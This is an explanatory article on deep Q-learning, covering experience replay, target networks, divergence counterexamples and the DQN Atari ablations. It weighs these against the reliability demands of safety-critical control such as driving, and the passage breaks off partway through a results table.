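# Target networks and experience replay in deep Q-learning, and the reliability of safety-critical policies

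## Background: action values, learned policies and what safety-critical control requires

Deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. A neural network estimates how much reward each available action will bring in the long run, and the program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The network learns partly from its own earlier estimates, which can make training unstable. Two techniques made the method workable between 2013 and 2015. Experience replay, which dates from the early 1990s, trains the network on randomly chosen records of past experience. The target network, a delayed copy of the main network, supplies the values that the main network is trained to match. Researchers have since applied deep Q-learning to driving and medical treatment, where a wrong action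 can injure or kill. Whether it is reliable enough for these uses depends on how reliability is defined.

### Action values in a driving example

Suppose a delivery vehicle has two actions, braking and continuing, and chooses one at every time step. The state is the situation it faces, which here is either a clear road or an obstacle ahead. After each action the vehicle receives a reward, which is 1 for making progress, 0 for losing time and −100 for a collision. A transition is a record of one step's state, action, reward and next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

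A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. It multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a short corridor that has a reward at one end. With γ = 0, only the cell next to the goal has an action with nonzero value. With γ = 1, every action in every cell has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't help it choose between actions. With γ = 0.9, the values favour the shortest path.

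The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the discounted sum of future rewards expected after taking that action there. For the best possible policy the action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over random outcomes. The equation defines each value in terms of the values one step later. Anyone who knows all the probabilities can solve it directly. Suppose that whenever the road is clear, an obstacle appears at the next step with probability 20%, and that continuing towards an obstacle has a 2% chance of causing a collision, which ends the trip.

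| State | Action | What happens | Q∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Continue | Reward 1, then clear road (80%) or obstacle (20%) | 8.47 |
| Clear road | Brake | Reward 0, then clear road (80%) or obstacle (20%) | 7.47 |
| Obstacle | Continue | Reward 1, then clear road (98%); or reward −100 and the trip ends (2%) | 6.45 |
| Obstacle | Brake | Reward 0, then clear road | 7.63 |

The best policy continues on a clear road and brakes for an obstacle. If V is the value of the better action in a state, then V(clear) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(clear) + 0.2 V(obstacle)] and V(obstacle) = 0.9 V(clear), which gives about 8.47 and 7.63. Even an endless run of rewards of 1 has a discounted total of only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so any estimate of an action value above 10 in this example must be wrong.

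### Learning the values from experience

A real vehicle does not come with a list of probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, needs only transitions. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after each transition it changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The expression r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, the bracketed term is the prediction error, and the step size η sets how far the entry moves towards the target. Suppose η = 0.1 and the table holds 6.0 for continuing towards an obstacle, 7.2 for braking, and 8.0 for the best action on a clear road. The vehicle continues without a collision, reaches a clear road, and receives a reward of 1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 8.0 = 8.2, the error is 2.2, and the new entry is 6.0 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 6.22.

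So an uneventful pass has raised the estimated value of the dangerous action. If the other estimates stay fixed, eight such passes in a row lift it to 7.25, above the estimate for braking, and the dangerous action becomes the preferred one. The probability of eight uneventful passes in a row is 0.98 to the eighth power, or about 85%. A collision on the next attempt would have a target of −100 and would drop the estimate to −3.47, but 24 more uneventful passes would bring it back above 7.2.

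Given the other entries, the correct value for continuing is 0.98 × 8.2 − 2 = 6.04. With a fixed step size, the entry never settles there, because recent experience gets too much weight and the effect of the collision gradually fades. This is why the convergence theorem for Q-learning restricts the step sizes. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that the entries converge to the optimal action values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each state-action pair add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet this last condition. With the other entries held fixed, they make each entry a plain average of its targets, so collisions count in proportion to how often they occur.

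Watkins and Dayan argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy without infinitely many trials of every state-action pair, though they concede that this may look like a strong demand. A vehicle would have to continue towards obstacles infinitely many times and sometimes hit them, which is one reason engineers train in simulators or from recorded data. Watkins and Dayan also note that an agent may reuse remembered episodes, but that this biases the values towards the sample it has experienced, and that unlimited reuse gives the best actions for that sample instead of for the real environment. For example, if a vehicle's recorded data contain no collisions, the best action for that sample is to continue even when an obstacle is ahead.

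The theorem also applies only to the tabular case. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists as a practical pitfall the assumption that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks.

### What changes when a network replaces the table

A table needs separate entries for every state, which is impractical when the state is a camera image. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, such as a neural network, whose adjustable weights let it compute a value for any input. A Q-network takes a state and returns one estimated value per action. Unlike a table, it also uses experience in one state to estimate values in similar states.

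That same sharing makes rare situations harder to reason about. In a table, the entry for a state-action pair that the learner never tried keeps its initial value, and an engineer can look it up and see that training never changed it. In a network, the value of an untried action in an unfamiliar state depends on weights fitted to other, more common states. That value may be sensible or badly wrong, and an engineer cannot tell which from the number alone.

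Q-learning also bootstraps, meaning that its training target includes its own estimate of the next state's value. In Murphy's corridor example, this spreads value back from the goal one step per successful episode. The last step before the goal gets a value of 1 after the first success, the step before it gets 0.9 after the second, and the step before that gets 0.81 after the third. The alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, waits until the episode ends and uses the rewards actually received. This avoids the feedback from estimates to targets, but the estimates vary a great deal between episodes and the method is often much less efficient.

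Here lies the difference from supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with fixed answers. A photograph labelled "pedestrian" keeps its label however the weights change. In Q-learning the weights w appear in both the prediction and the target:

w ← w + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w) − Q(s, a; w) ] ∇Q(s, a; w)

The last factor, the gradient, gives the direction in which the weights must move to raise the prediction. In the first update above, raising a table entry from 6.0 to 6.22 leaves the target at 8.2, so the error shrinks from 2.2 to 1.98. If a network makes the same correction, its estimate for the clear road might also rise, say from 8.0 to 8.2, because the two states share weights. The target would then rise to 8.38, and the error would still be 2.16. Murphy points out that an update of this form takes the gradient of the prediction only, treats the target as a constant,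 and does not correspond to gradient descent on any objective function. Taking enough small steps is therefore not guaranteed to reduce a fixed measure of error, and in some cases the estimates diverge.

On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy currently choosing the actions, while off-policy learning estimates the value of one policy from data that another produced. Suppose the vehicle passes the obstacle and then, to explore, brakes at random on the clear road, an action with a table value of 7.0. SARSA, an on-policy method, computes its target from the action actually taken, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 7.0 = 7.3. Q-learning, which is off-policy, uses the best action whether or not the vehicle took it, so its target remains 8.2. Q-learning can therefore learn from old data, another controller's logs or deliberately suboptimal exploration, but the mix of situations in the data may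 differ from the mix the learned policy will encounter in use.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

A safety-critical policy here means one whose wrong actions can cause death, injury or other serious harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, list aircraft, industrial plants, railways and weapons among the systems whose computers carry such risks. In their account, the natural measure of reliability is failures per hour for a controller that acts all the time, and the probability of failing when called upon for an emergency shutdown system. The required level also depends on the use. The most quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours for civil transport aircraft, whereas a moderately dependable surgical robot might already reduce risk, because human surgeons fail fairly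 often.

The reliability of a policy trained by deep Q-learning could mean at least three different things. Training is stable if the value estimates stay within the range that the rewards allow and settle as updates continue. Training is reproducible if runs that differ only in their random seeds produce policies that choose the same actions. Finally, the frozen policy, whose weights no longer change once it is in use, should act safely in rare events, which are situations that occur so seldom in training that few or no recorded transitions include them.

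None of these guarantees another. If the training data contain no collision, the values can converge smoothly, and to the same result in every run, yet still favour the dangerous action. Two runs can produce policies that use different lanes and are both safe. Even bad estimates can yield a good policy, because only their order matters. Adding 50 to all four values in the table above, for example, would not change the vehicle's behaviour. Stability and reproducibility are still useful, since an engineer who cannot get the same policy twice will struggle to say what a test of one policy implies about the next. But they are properties of the training process, and the vehicle on the road runs the frozen policy which that process produced.

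### Why average reward is a poor measure of safety

Researchers usually judge a trained policy by its average reward. Suppose the vehicle decides once per second, or 3,600 times an hour, and the penalty for a collision is still 100. A policy that collides once in a million hours loses about 0.00000003 of reward per decision to collisions. A policy that collides a thousand times as often, once in a thousand hours, loses about 0.00003. Neither figure would stand out against an average reward near 1, and a 100-hour test of the worse policy would contain no collision about nine times in ten. Common ways of summarising results can hide failures further. Murphy relays a recommendation to report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because results vary so much between runs. The interquartile mean is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it discards the worst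 quarter of the scores.

The direct approach is to count failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a program that fails on each input with the same small probability p. After n inputs the chance of no failure is (1 − p) to the power n, which for small p is very close to exp(−λT), where λ is the failure rate per hour and T is the number of hours. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a failure-free test must be long enough that a system failing at rate λ would get through it only 5% of the time:

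exp(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0/λ

For a claim of fewer than one failure per million hours, T is about three million hours, or roughly 340 years of continuous driving by one vehicle. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table with the same figure from an annex to IEC 61508, an international safety standard. At one failure per billion hours, T rises to three billion hours.

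The amount of driving needed to demonstrate safety depends heavily on the severity of the event. *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018) quotes a calculation by the research institute RAND that self-driving cars would need 275 million failure-free miles to show a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. RAND also puts reported injuries on American roads at 77 per 100 million miles, and the same formula gives only about four million failure-free miles for that rate.

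These totals assume no failures and no changes. One failure raises a total of three million hours to about 4.7 million, if the policy stays the same. If engineers retrain the policy to remove the fault, Daniels and Tudor would have them restart the count unless they can justify keeping the old data, because the evidence applies only to the tested version. This is a problem for a learned policy because a retrained network may behave differently in many states unrelated to the fault.

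A simulator can run thousands of vehicles faster than real time, but this helps only to the extent that the simulated situations match real ones. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use, and that reliability always means reliability in a particular environment. The builders of a simulator are likely to know least about how often rare events occur and what form they take.

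Daniels and Tudor go further and reject the assumption that most software has a constant failure probability. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure and then fail the next day. They also describe a counter that overflows after 65,535 correct runs. The counter example hardly applies to a frozen network without memory, which has no counter to overflow. But the calendar example applies in full, because roads, weather and other drivers change while the network's weights stay fixed.

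A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that anyone building a vehicle would take precautions that give some confidence in it before it drives, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. This seems right, and it means that the figure of three million hours applies when nothing else is known about the system. For a Q-network, though, some of that other knowledge would have to be about its training, starting with whether its value estimates converge.

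## 1989 to 2005: why Q-learning with approximate values could diverge

Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof covers only tables, but researchers also combined Q-learning and related methods with neural networks. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, describe the results as mixed. The most notable success was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played at a world-class level. The same paper gives a small example in which the estimates grow without limit, even though the approximation could represent the correct values exactly.

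### Two states that share one weight

The example has two states, A and B. State A always leads to B, and B always leads back to itself. Neither state offers a choice of actions, and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. A single weight w determines both estimated values, which are w for A and 2w for B. Setting w = 0 gives the correct value for both states.

Suppose the learner updates only A, a version of the example that van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use to explain the problem. The target for A is the discounted value of B, which is 2γw, and the prediction is w. The update is

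w ← w + η [ 2γw − w ] = w + η (2γ − 1) w

If γ is above 1/2, the target is always further from zero than the prediction, and each update moves w away from the correct answer. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update and about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. The gap between prediction and target never closes because raising w by 1 raises the target by 1.8. A smaller step size only slows the growth. At 0.01, the same increase takes about 970 updates.

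### Why the mix of updates matters

Updating only A is artificial, because a learner that followed the process would visit A once and then stay in B forever. Changing the original example so that B leads back to itself with probability 0.9 and to A with probability 0.1 makes both states recur. The rewards are still zero and w = 0 is still correct. The estimate at B changes by 2 when w changes by 1, so the gradient there is 2, which doubles the effect of an error at B. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the possible updates are as follows.

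| Transition | Prediction | Target | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | w | 1.8w | 1.08w |
| B to B | 2w | 1.8w | 0.96w |
| B to A | 2w | 0.9w | 0.78w |

A learner that follows the process makes ten updates at B, on average, for every update at A. Nine of the ten are transitions back to B and one is a transition to A. Together, these eleven updates multiply w by 1.08 × 0.96⁹ × 0.78, or about 0.58, so w shrinks towards zero. Now suppose the update rule and the transitions stay the same, but the learner updates A and B equally often. Ten updates at B then come with ten at A, and the factor is 1.08¹⁰ × 0.96⁹ × 0.78, or about 1.17. The weight grows by about 17% every 20 updates, and about 2,200-fold in a thousand.

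Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved a general version of this result for temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy and has no maximum over actions. With linear function approximation, where each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, TD learning converges if the learner samples states at their steady-state frequencies, the long-run share of time the process spends in each state. It can diverge if the sampling frequencies are independent of how the process moves. An engineer may have good reasons to train a vehicle on rare events, such as obstacles, more often than the vehicle meets them, but the convergence proof doesn't cover that training.

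### Baird's counterexample

In the original example, the estimates diverge with only one weight for two states. When van Hasselt and colleagues added a second adjustable weight, the estimates grew at first but then returned to zero. However, a counterexample that Leemon Baird published in 1995 shows that extra weights do not always prevent divergence.

The usual textbook version has seven states and eight weights. Six outer states have estimated values 2w₁ + w₈, 2w₂ + w₈ and so on up to 2w₆ + w₈, while the seventh has the estimated value w₇ + 2w₈. All rewards are zero. One action leads to the seventh state and the other leads to one of the outer states at random. The learner evaluates a policy that always goes to the seventh state, but it collects data with a policy that goes there only one time in seven, so all seven states appear equally often in the data.

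Suppose w₇ is 10 and every other weight is 1. The outer states then have estimates of 3, and the seventh has an estimate of 12. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target for each outer state is 11.88, which is 8.88 above its estimate. If the learner updates all seven states once with a step size of 0.01, the outer estimates rise to 3.89. But six of the seven updates also raise the shared weight w₈, which counts double in the seventh state, so that state's estimate rises to 13.06. The outer estimates are now 9.04 below their new target. Further updates make the weights grow without limit.

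Baird's example shows that a learner can represent every value a table can and still diverge, because its weights spread each correction to other states. Its eight weights can represent any values for the seven states exactly, so the divergence is not due to limited capacity. The weights also diverge when every update uses exact averages instead of random transitions, which rules out sampling noise as the cause.

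Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, credits a family of algorithms called gradient TD with removing the divergence in the example. However, van Hasselt and colleagues note that researchers mostly have not extended such remedies to non-linear approximation, which includes neural networks, and that few practitioners use them.

### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. With all three present, value estimates can diverge. In the two-state example, removing any one of them stops the growth:

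- With a table instead of a shared weight, raising the estimate for A leaves the estimate for B alone.
- Without bootstrapping, the target for A is the total reward actually received, which is zero, so each update shrinks w by 10%.
- With on-policy data, the frequent updates at B outweigh the growth caused by the updates at A.

Q-learning with a neural network has all three. Wiering (2004) explains how the problem can arise while an agent explores. The agent may stay in the same state for a while and keep updating towards the largest action value there. That value rises with every update because the states share parameters. In the driving example, a vehicle might keep braking at random on a clear road while its targets use the value of continuing. It isn't trying that action, so nothing corrects the value if it is too high.

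A method that has all three parts of the triad can diverge but does not always do so, and van Hasselt and colleagues later counted how often it happens in deep networks. A method that lacks one of the parts can still diverge. The 1997 proof assumes a fixed policy, whereas the policy in Q-learning changes along with the estimates. Fairbank and Alonso constructed a problem in which several algorithms diverge when the agent always takes the action that looks best, including TD(1), which does not bootstrap.

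Training can also fail while the estimates stay within bounds. The 1998 paper *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* lists several algorithms, including Q-learning, that on some simple problems either diverge or swing between the best and worst possible policies, even with unlimited training and slowly decreasing step sizes. Bertsekas (1995), in *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*, gives an example where the final estimates are as accurate as the approximation allows when the learner does not bootstrap, but in some cases very poor when it bootstraps after every step. An engineer who monitored training only for exploding values would miss both failures, and either could leave a vehicle with a dangerous policy.

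### Lin's experience replay

Experience replay, one of the two later remedies, began as a way to learn faster. Ordinary Q-learning uses each transition once and then discards it. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, considered this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others are undesirable to repeat, for example because they involve damage. A robot that learns faster is also likely to suffer less damage. Lin's method stores transitions and presents them to the learning rule again as if they had just happened.

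Replay also spreads value through a sequence of actions faster. In the corridor example, replaying a single successful episode in reverse order can carry value from the goal to the start in one pass, instead of moving it back one step per episode.

Lin tested experience replay in a simulated world of 25 by 25 cells with obstacles, 15 pieces of food and four moving enemies. The agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It received 0.4 for food and −1 for dying, either by colliding with an enemy or by running out of energy. After each game it replayed between 4 and 12 of the latest 100 games, drawn at random with a strong preference for recent ones. Replay made learning much faster but made little difference to how well the agents eventually performed.

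The best agent combined replay with two demonstration games that Lin had played himself. Over 8,000 test games, it collected an average of 12.1 of the 15 pieces of food. Enemies killed it in 31.9% of the games, and it ran out of energy in another 28.2%. It therefore died in about three games out of five, which would be hard to tell from the average amount of food alone.

Lin also warned against replaying actions that the current policy would no longer take. Replaying them does no harm when Q-learning uses a table, but in a network, where states share weights, a long run of bad experiences can make the network underestimate good actions. Lin therefore replayed an action only if the current policy's probability of choosing it was above a minimum. Minimums of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave similar results, but performance was bad without a minimum.

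This filter kept the training data closer to on-policy, which reduced the off-policy part of the deadly triad. The drawback for safety is that once a vehicle has learned to brake for obstacles, the filter could exclude the records of the collisions it learned from.

Lin also warns against replaying the same experience too often. In his example, an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and no penalty the other 20%. An agent that has just avoided the penalty, and then trains on that one experience many times, will estimate that the action is harmless. In the driving example, replaying a single uneventful pass eight times would be enough to make continuing towards an obstacle look better than braking. Lin adds that replay is useful only if the environment's rules do not change quickly, since old experience may otherwise be irrelevant or harmful.

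### Neural fitted Q iteration

Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, took replay further. In his experience, the main reason for slow and unreliable learning was that adjusting a network for one state and action caused unpredictable changes elsewhere. Learning a good policy typically took tens of thousands of episodes. His method stores every transition and then works in rounds:

1. Use the current network, Qₖ, to compute the target r + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′) for every stored transition.
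2. Hold these targets fixed and train the network on the whole store, in several complete sweeps, to obtain Qₖ₊₁.
3. Compute all the targets again with Qₖ₊₁ and repeat.

Riedmiller minimises costs where this description maximises rewards, but the method is the same. The targets stay fixed while the weights change within a round, so each round is an ordinary supervised learning problem. This let him use Rprop, a fast training procedure for fixed data sets that needs little tuning. Training on the whole store also means that a correction in one region cannot worsen the estimates in another unnoticed, as long as the store contains transitions from both. Estimates for a rare event that is missing from the store do not have this protection.

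Riedmiller's simplest test was to balance a simulated pole for five minutes. The training data came from episodes of random actions, each about six steps long. He ran every experiment 50 times, with new data and new initial weights each time, and counted a run as successful only if its policy balanced the pole in every test.

| Random training episodes | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 23 |
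| 100 | 44 |
| 150 | 48 |
| 200 | 50 |

Two hundred episodes amount to only about two minutes of data in real time. The results are also early evidence about reproducibility. With enough data, every run produced a policy that succeeded at the task, although Riedmiller did not check whether the policies chose the same actions. Training time was less consistent. In another test, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the number of steps before the first successful policy ranged from 356 to 10,054. In *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007) used the method to steer a real car, training on data from real driving rather than a simulator.

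Fixed targets do not guarantee convergence, however. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original calculation for the two-state example already used them. It fixes the targets for A and B, both of which equal 2γw, and then chooses the new weight w′ that minimises the total squared error:

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)², which is smallest at w′ = (6γ/5) w

The weight diverges whenever γ exceeds 5/6, and with γ = 0.9 it grows by 8% per round. The mix of data also matters. In the modified example, where B sometimes leads back to A, fitting A and B with equal weight makes w grow by about 4% per round. If the learner had followed the process, the store would hold ten transitions from B for each one from A, and w would shrink by about 12% per round.

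Riedmiller's experiments could not have revealed unlimited growth in the estimates, because the output of his networks always lay between 0 and 1. Lin's outputs lay between −1 and 1. These limits keep the estimates finite but don't ensure that they are correct. If a vehicle's estimates for braking and continuing are both stuck at the upper limit, it has no basis for choosing between the two actions.

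### The cost of refitting and the view before 2013

Riedmiller measured learning effort mainly by the number of interactions with the machine, and by that measure his method was very efficient. Computing time was a minor concern because the networks were tiny. The pole-balancing network had three inputs, two layers of five neurons and one output, which makes 56 adjustable weights if each neuron has a bias. Its largest training sets held a few thousand transitions.

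Every round requires several sweeps through the entire store, and the computation per sweep grows with both the number of transitions and the size of the network. A sweep through a million transitions with a million-weight network would take roughly 15 million times as much computation as a sweep through 1,200 transitions with 56 weights. In the hill-climbing test, Riedmiller also added new transitions after each episode and then ran another round on everything collected so far, so doubling the number of episodes roughly quadruples the total work. Updating the network after each new transition took far less computation, but he had found this procedure unreliable.

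Tsitsiklis and Van Roy wrote that the performance of methods using neural networks was very hard to analyse, so they concentrated on simpler approximations for which they could prove convergence. One such approximation groups similar states and stores a single value for each group. Even with this approximation, the worst-case error grows very large as the discount factor approaches 1, and most applications set it close to 1.

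Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2020) that before 2013 researchers widely regarded neural networks as too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games, and that many disappointing Master's theses seemed to confirm this. Tesauro's backgammon program was a prominent exception, and Riedmiller's controllers worked well on small problems. The theoretical case against networks was weaker than the practical one. The counterexamples proved that divergence was possible, but they gave little indication of how often a large network would diverge on a realistic task, and van Hasselt and colleagues describe them as typically contrived.

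## 2013 to 2015: the deep Q-network adds replay and a target network

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind, an AI company in London, showed in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning could train a large neural network to play video games. They used seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The network received only the screen images, and its reward was the change in score. It beat an expert human player on three of the games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, it averaged 168 points against the human's 31. It did much worse than the human at games that need longer plans, such as Q*bert, where it scored 1,952 against the human's 18,900.

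In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published a larger study, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a separate network on each of 49 games, with the same settings for all of them. Their method outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 games. On 29 games it achieved more than 75% of a professional games tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as 0%. The network, which they called a deep Q-network (DQN), has about 1.7 million adjustable weights, compared with 56 in Riedmiller's pole-balancing network. Riedmiller was an author of both papers, and the algorithm resembles his fitted Q iteration in several ways.

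### The training loop

Training starts with 50,000 random steps, which fill part of the replay buffer with varied experience. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, found this detail in the original code when they reproduced the results. The 2015 algorithm then repeats six steps:

1. Act. The agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps and then stays at 0.1.
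2. Store the transition in the replay buffer, which holds the latest million. Once the buffer is full, each new transition overwrites the oldest one.
3. After every fourth action, draw 32 transitions from the buffer at random, each with the same probability.
4. Compute a target for each of them. The target is y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w⁻), with γ = 0.99, or just y = r if the episode ended there.
5. Change the weights w by one gradient step that reduces the squared errors (y − Q(s, a; w))².
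6. After every C updates, copy w into w⁻.

The weights w belong to the online network, which changes at every update and chooses the actions. The weights w⁻ belong to the target network, a delayed copy used only to supply targets. C is the update period. If C is 10,000, the online network trains on 320,000 randomly drawn transitions before the target network changes.

Mnih and colleagues measure training in frames, and 50 million of their frames amount to 38 days of play. The console shows 60 images a second, so each of these frames must be one step of the agent, which repeats its chosen action for four images. The replay buffer holds a million steps, or about 18.5 hours of play. A transition stays in the buffer for 250,000 updates, and each update samples 32 transitions, so the algorithm uses each transition eight times on average before overwriting it.

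Steps 4 to 6 resemble the rounds of fitted Q iteration, except that the deep Q-network trains on small random samples instead of the whole store, so the computation per update doesn't grow with the store's size. Mnih and colleagues considered fitted Q iteration stable but too inefficient for large networks, because it retrains the network from scratch hundreds of times. In the Duke University lecture slides *DQN and Atari Games*, Parr (2025) describes replay and the target network as two steps towards fitted Q iteration. Similarly, *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) analyses the algorithm as an outer loop that sets new targets and an inner loop that fits the network to them.

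### The 2013 version had no target network

The 2013 algorithm used experience replay, but its pseudocode computes both the prediction and the target from the current weights. The paper's equations compute the target from the previous iteration's weights, but these are only one update old when the weights change at every update.

Mnih and colleagues reported no divergence in any of their 2013 experiments. To check, they collected a fixed set of game states before training and tracked the highest action value in each state, averaged over the set. This average rose smoothly, but the game scores were so noisy that learning hardly seemed steady. They attributed the noise to small changes in the weights, which can greatly change which states the policy visits.

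A smooth average of the estimated action values is good evidence that the estimates did not grow without bound, but weak evidence that they are accurate. In the 2015 study, every training reward lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so no action could have a true value above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The published averages for Space Invaders and Seaquest stay below about 11, so the estimates could be several times too high and still be well under 100.

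### The reasons for replay

Both papers give the same three arguments for replay. The first is efficiency, since each transition can contribute to several updates. Lin had made this argument in 1992.

The second argument is that drawing transitions at random from the buffer breaks up runs of correlated ones. Successive screens in a game are nearly identical, so 32 consecutive transitions contain much less information than 32 from different games. Consecutive transitions also tend to push the weights in the same direction, which makes the updates vary more from one batch to the next.

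The third argument is that replay weakens the feedback between the policy and its training data. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, an agent that rates moving left as its best action trains mostly on data from the left-hand side of the screen. If an update makes moving right look better, the data shift to the right-hand side. A vehicle could get into a similar loop if it learned to avoid a road and then stopped collecting data about it. The replay buffer mixes data from many past versions of the policy, so the training data change more gradually.

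Replay has a drawback: it makes learning off-policy, which is one part of the deadly triad. A stored transition may come from a policy that is hundreds of thousands of updates old. Lin filtered out actions that the current policy would hardly ever take, but the deep Q-network has no such filter. There was therefore no theoretical guarantee that replay would make training more stable. Roderick and colleagues suggest that collecting four new transitions per update helps a little, because it keeps the buffer closer to the current policy's behaviour than collecting one would.

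### The reason for the target network

Mnih and colleagues added the target network because an update that raises the estimate for one state often raises the estimates for the next state too, which raises the target. In the driving example, a single correction also raised the target from 8.2 to 8.38, so the error hardly shrank. With a target network, the copy's estimate for the clear road stays at 8.0, so the target stays at 8.2 and the error falls from 2.2 to 1.98. Further updates can remove the remaining error before the target network is next updated.

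Mnih and colleagues claim that this delay makes divergence or oscillation much less likely, but they do not claim to rule it out. In the earlier two-state example, a target network slows divergence without stopping it. If the learner updates only state A, whose target was 1.8w, the target network holds that target at 1.8 times the value w had at the last copy. If the update period is long enough, w settles at that target, and the next copy raises the target by another factor of 1.8. With C = 10,000, w grows about 2,100-fold in 13 copies, or 130,000 updates. Without the target network, the same growth takes about 100 updates.

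Slower divergence is still useful when other data, such as transitions from state B, can correct the estimates in the meantime. Brunskill (2022) points out in *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning that the target network's second set of weights doubles the memory needed for weights but not the computing time.

### Switching each device off

Mnih and colleagues tested both techniques with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. They trained agents on five games for 10 million steps, a fifth of the usual length, with replay on or off and the target network on or off. The scores below come from Parr's slides, and Brunskill's figures differ by at most one point.

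| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Agents with both replay and a target network scored highest on every game. Replay usually improved scores more than the target network did, especially in Breakout, where it multiplied the score by 80 without a target network and by 32 with one. Adding the target network to replay raised scores by 21% to 32% in Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders, and by 81% in River Raid. It multiplied the Seaquest score by 3.5.

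Seaquest is also the only game where the target network alone beat replay alone, by 1,003 to 823. The evidence that this reflects a real feature of the game is thin, because the caption of the original table mentions no repeated runs with different random seeds. When Roderick and colleagues later trained the full algorithm on Seaquest, its score varied by about 1,000 points around an average of 6,309 in 30 test games. This is variation between test games rather than between training runs, but it suggests caution about a difference of 180 points.

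Brunskill also compares the deep network with linear function approximation. On Seaquest, the linear version scored 656, while the deep network without replay or a target network scored about 276. Brunskill concludes that a deep network alone sometimes made performance worse. However, Mnih and colleagues gave their linear version both replay and a target network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deep network. With both additions, the deep network scored 2,894.

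The scores in the table are also higher than ordinary averages would be, because Mnih and colleagues reported only the best of 120 evaluations for each combination. They tried three learning rates, which set the size of each gradient step, and evaluated each agent every 250,000 training steps, for 40 evaluations per agent. If an agent averaged 317 once and 150 for the rest of its training, the table would show 317. Two of the three learning rates could have failed completely without affecting the result. The scores therefore show what each combination could achieve with a good learning rate and a well-timed stop, but not how reliably it trains.

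All combinations used the standard settings except for the learning rate. The team had found these settings through an informal search on five games, including Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The search probably used the complete algorithm, so the settings may suit it better than they suit the reduced versions. Tuning is very unlikely to close a gap between 3 and 317, but it might close some of the smaller ones.

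The ablation is strong evidence that replay and the target network raise scores, but much weaker evidence for Mnih and colleagues' explanations of why they do. Replay both reuses transitions and shuffles them, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Testing an agent that used each transition once but in random order would help separate them. It is also unclear from the published scores whether the weaker agents failed because their value estimates diverged or because they learned too slowly.

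### Scores that rise and then collapse

Roderick and colleagues reproduced the full algorithm on three games, training each agent for 50 million steps. Their results were similar to the original ones.

| Game | Roderick and colleagues | Mnih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.7 (± 1.1) | 18.9 (± 1.3) |
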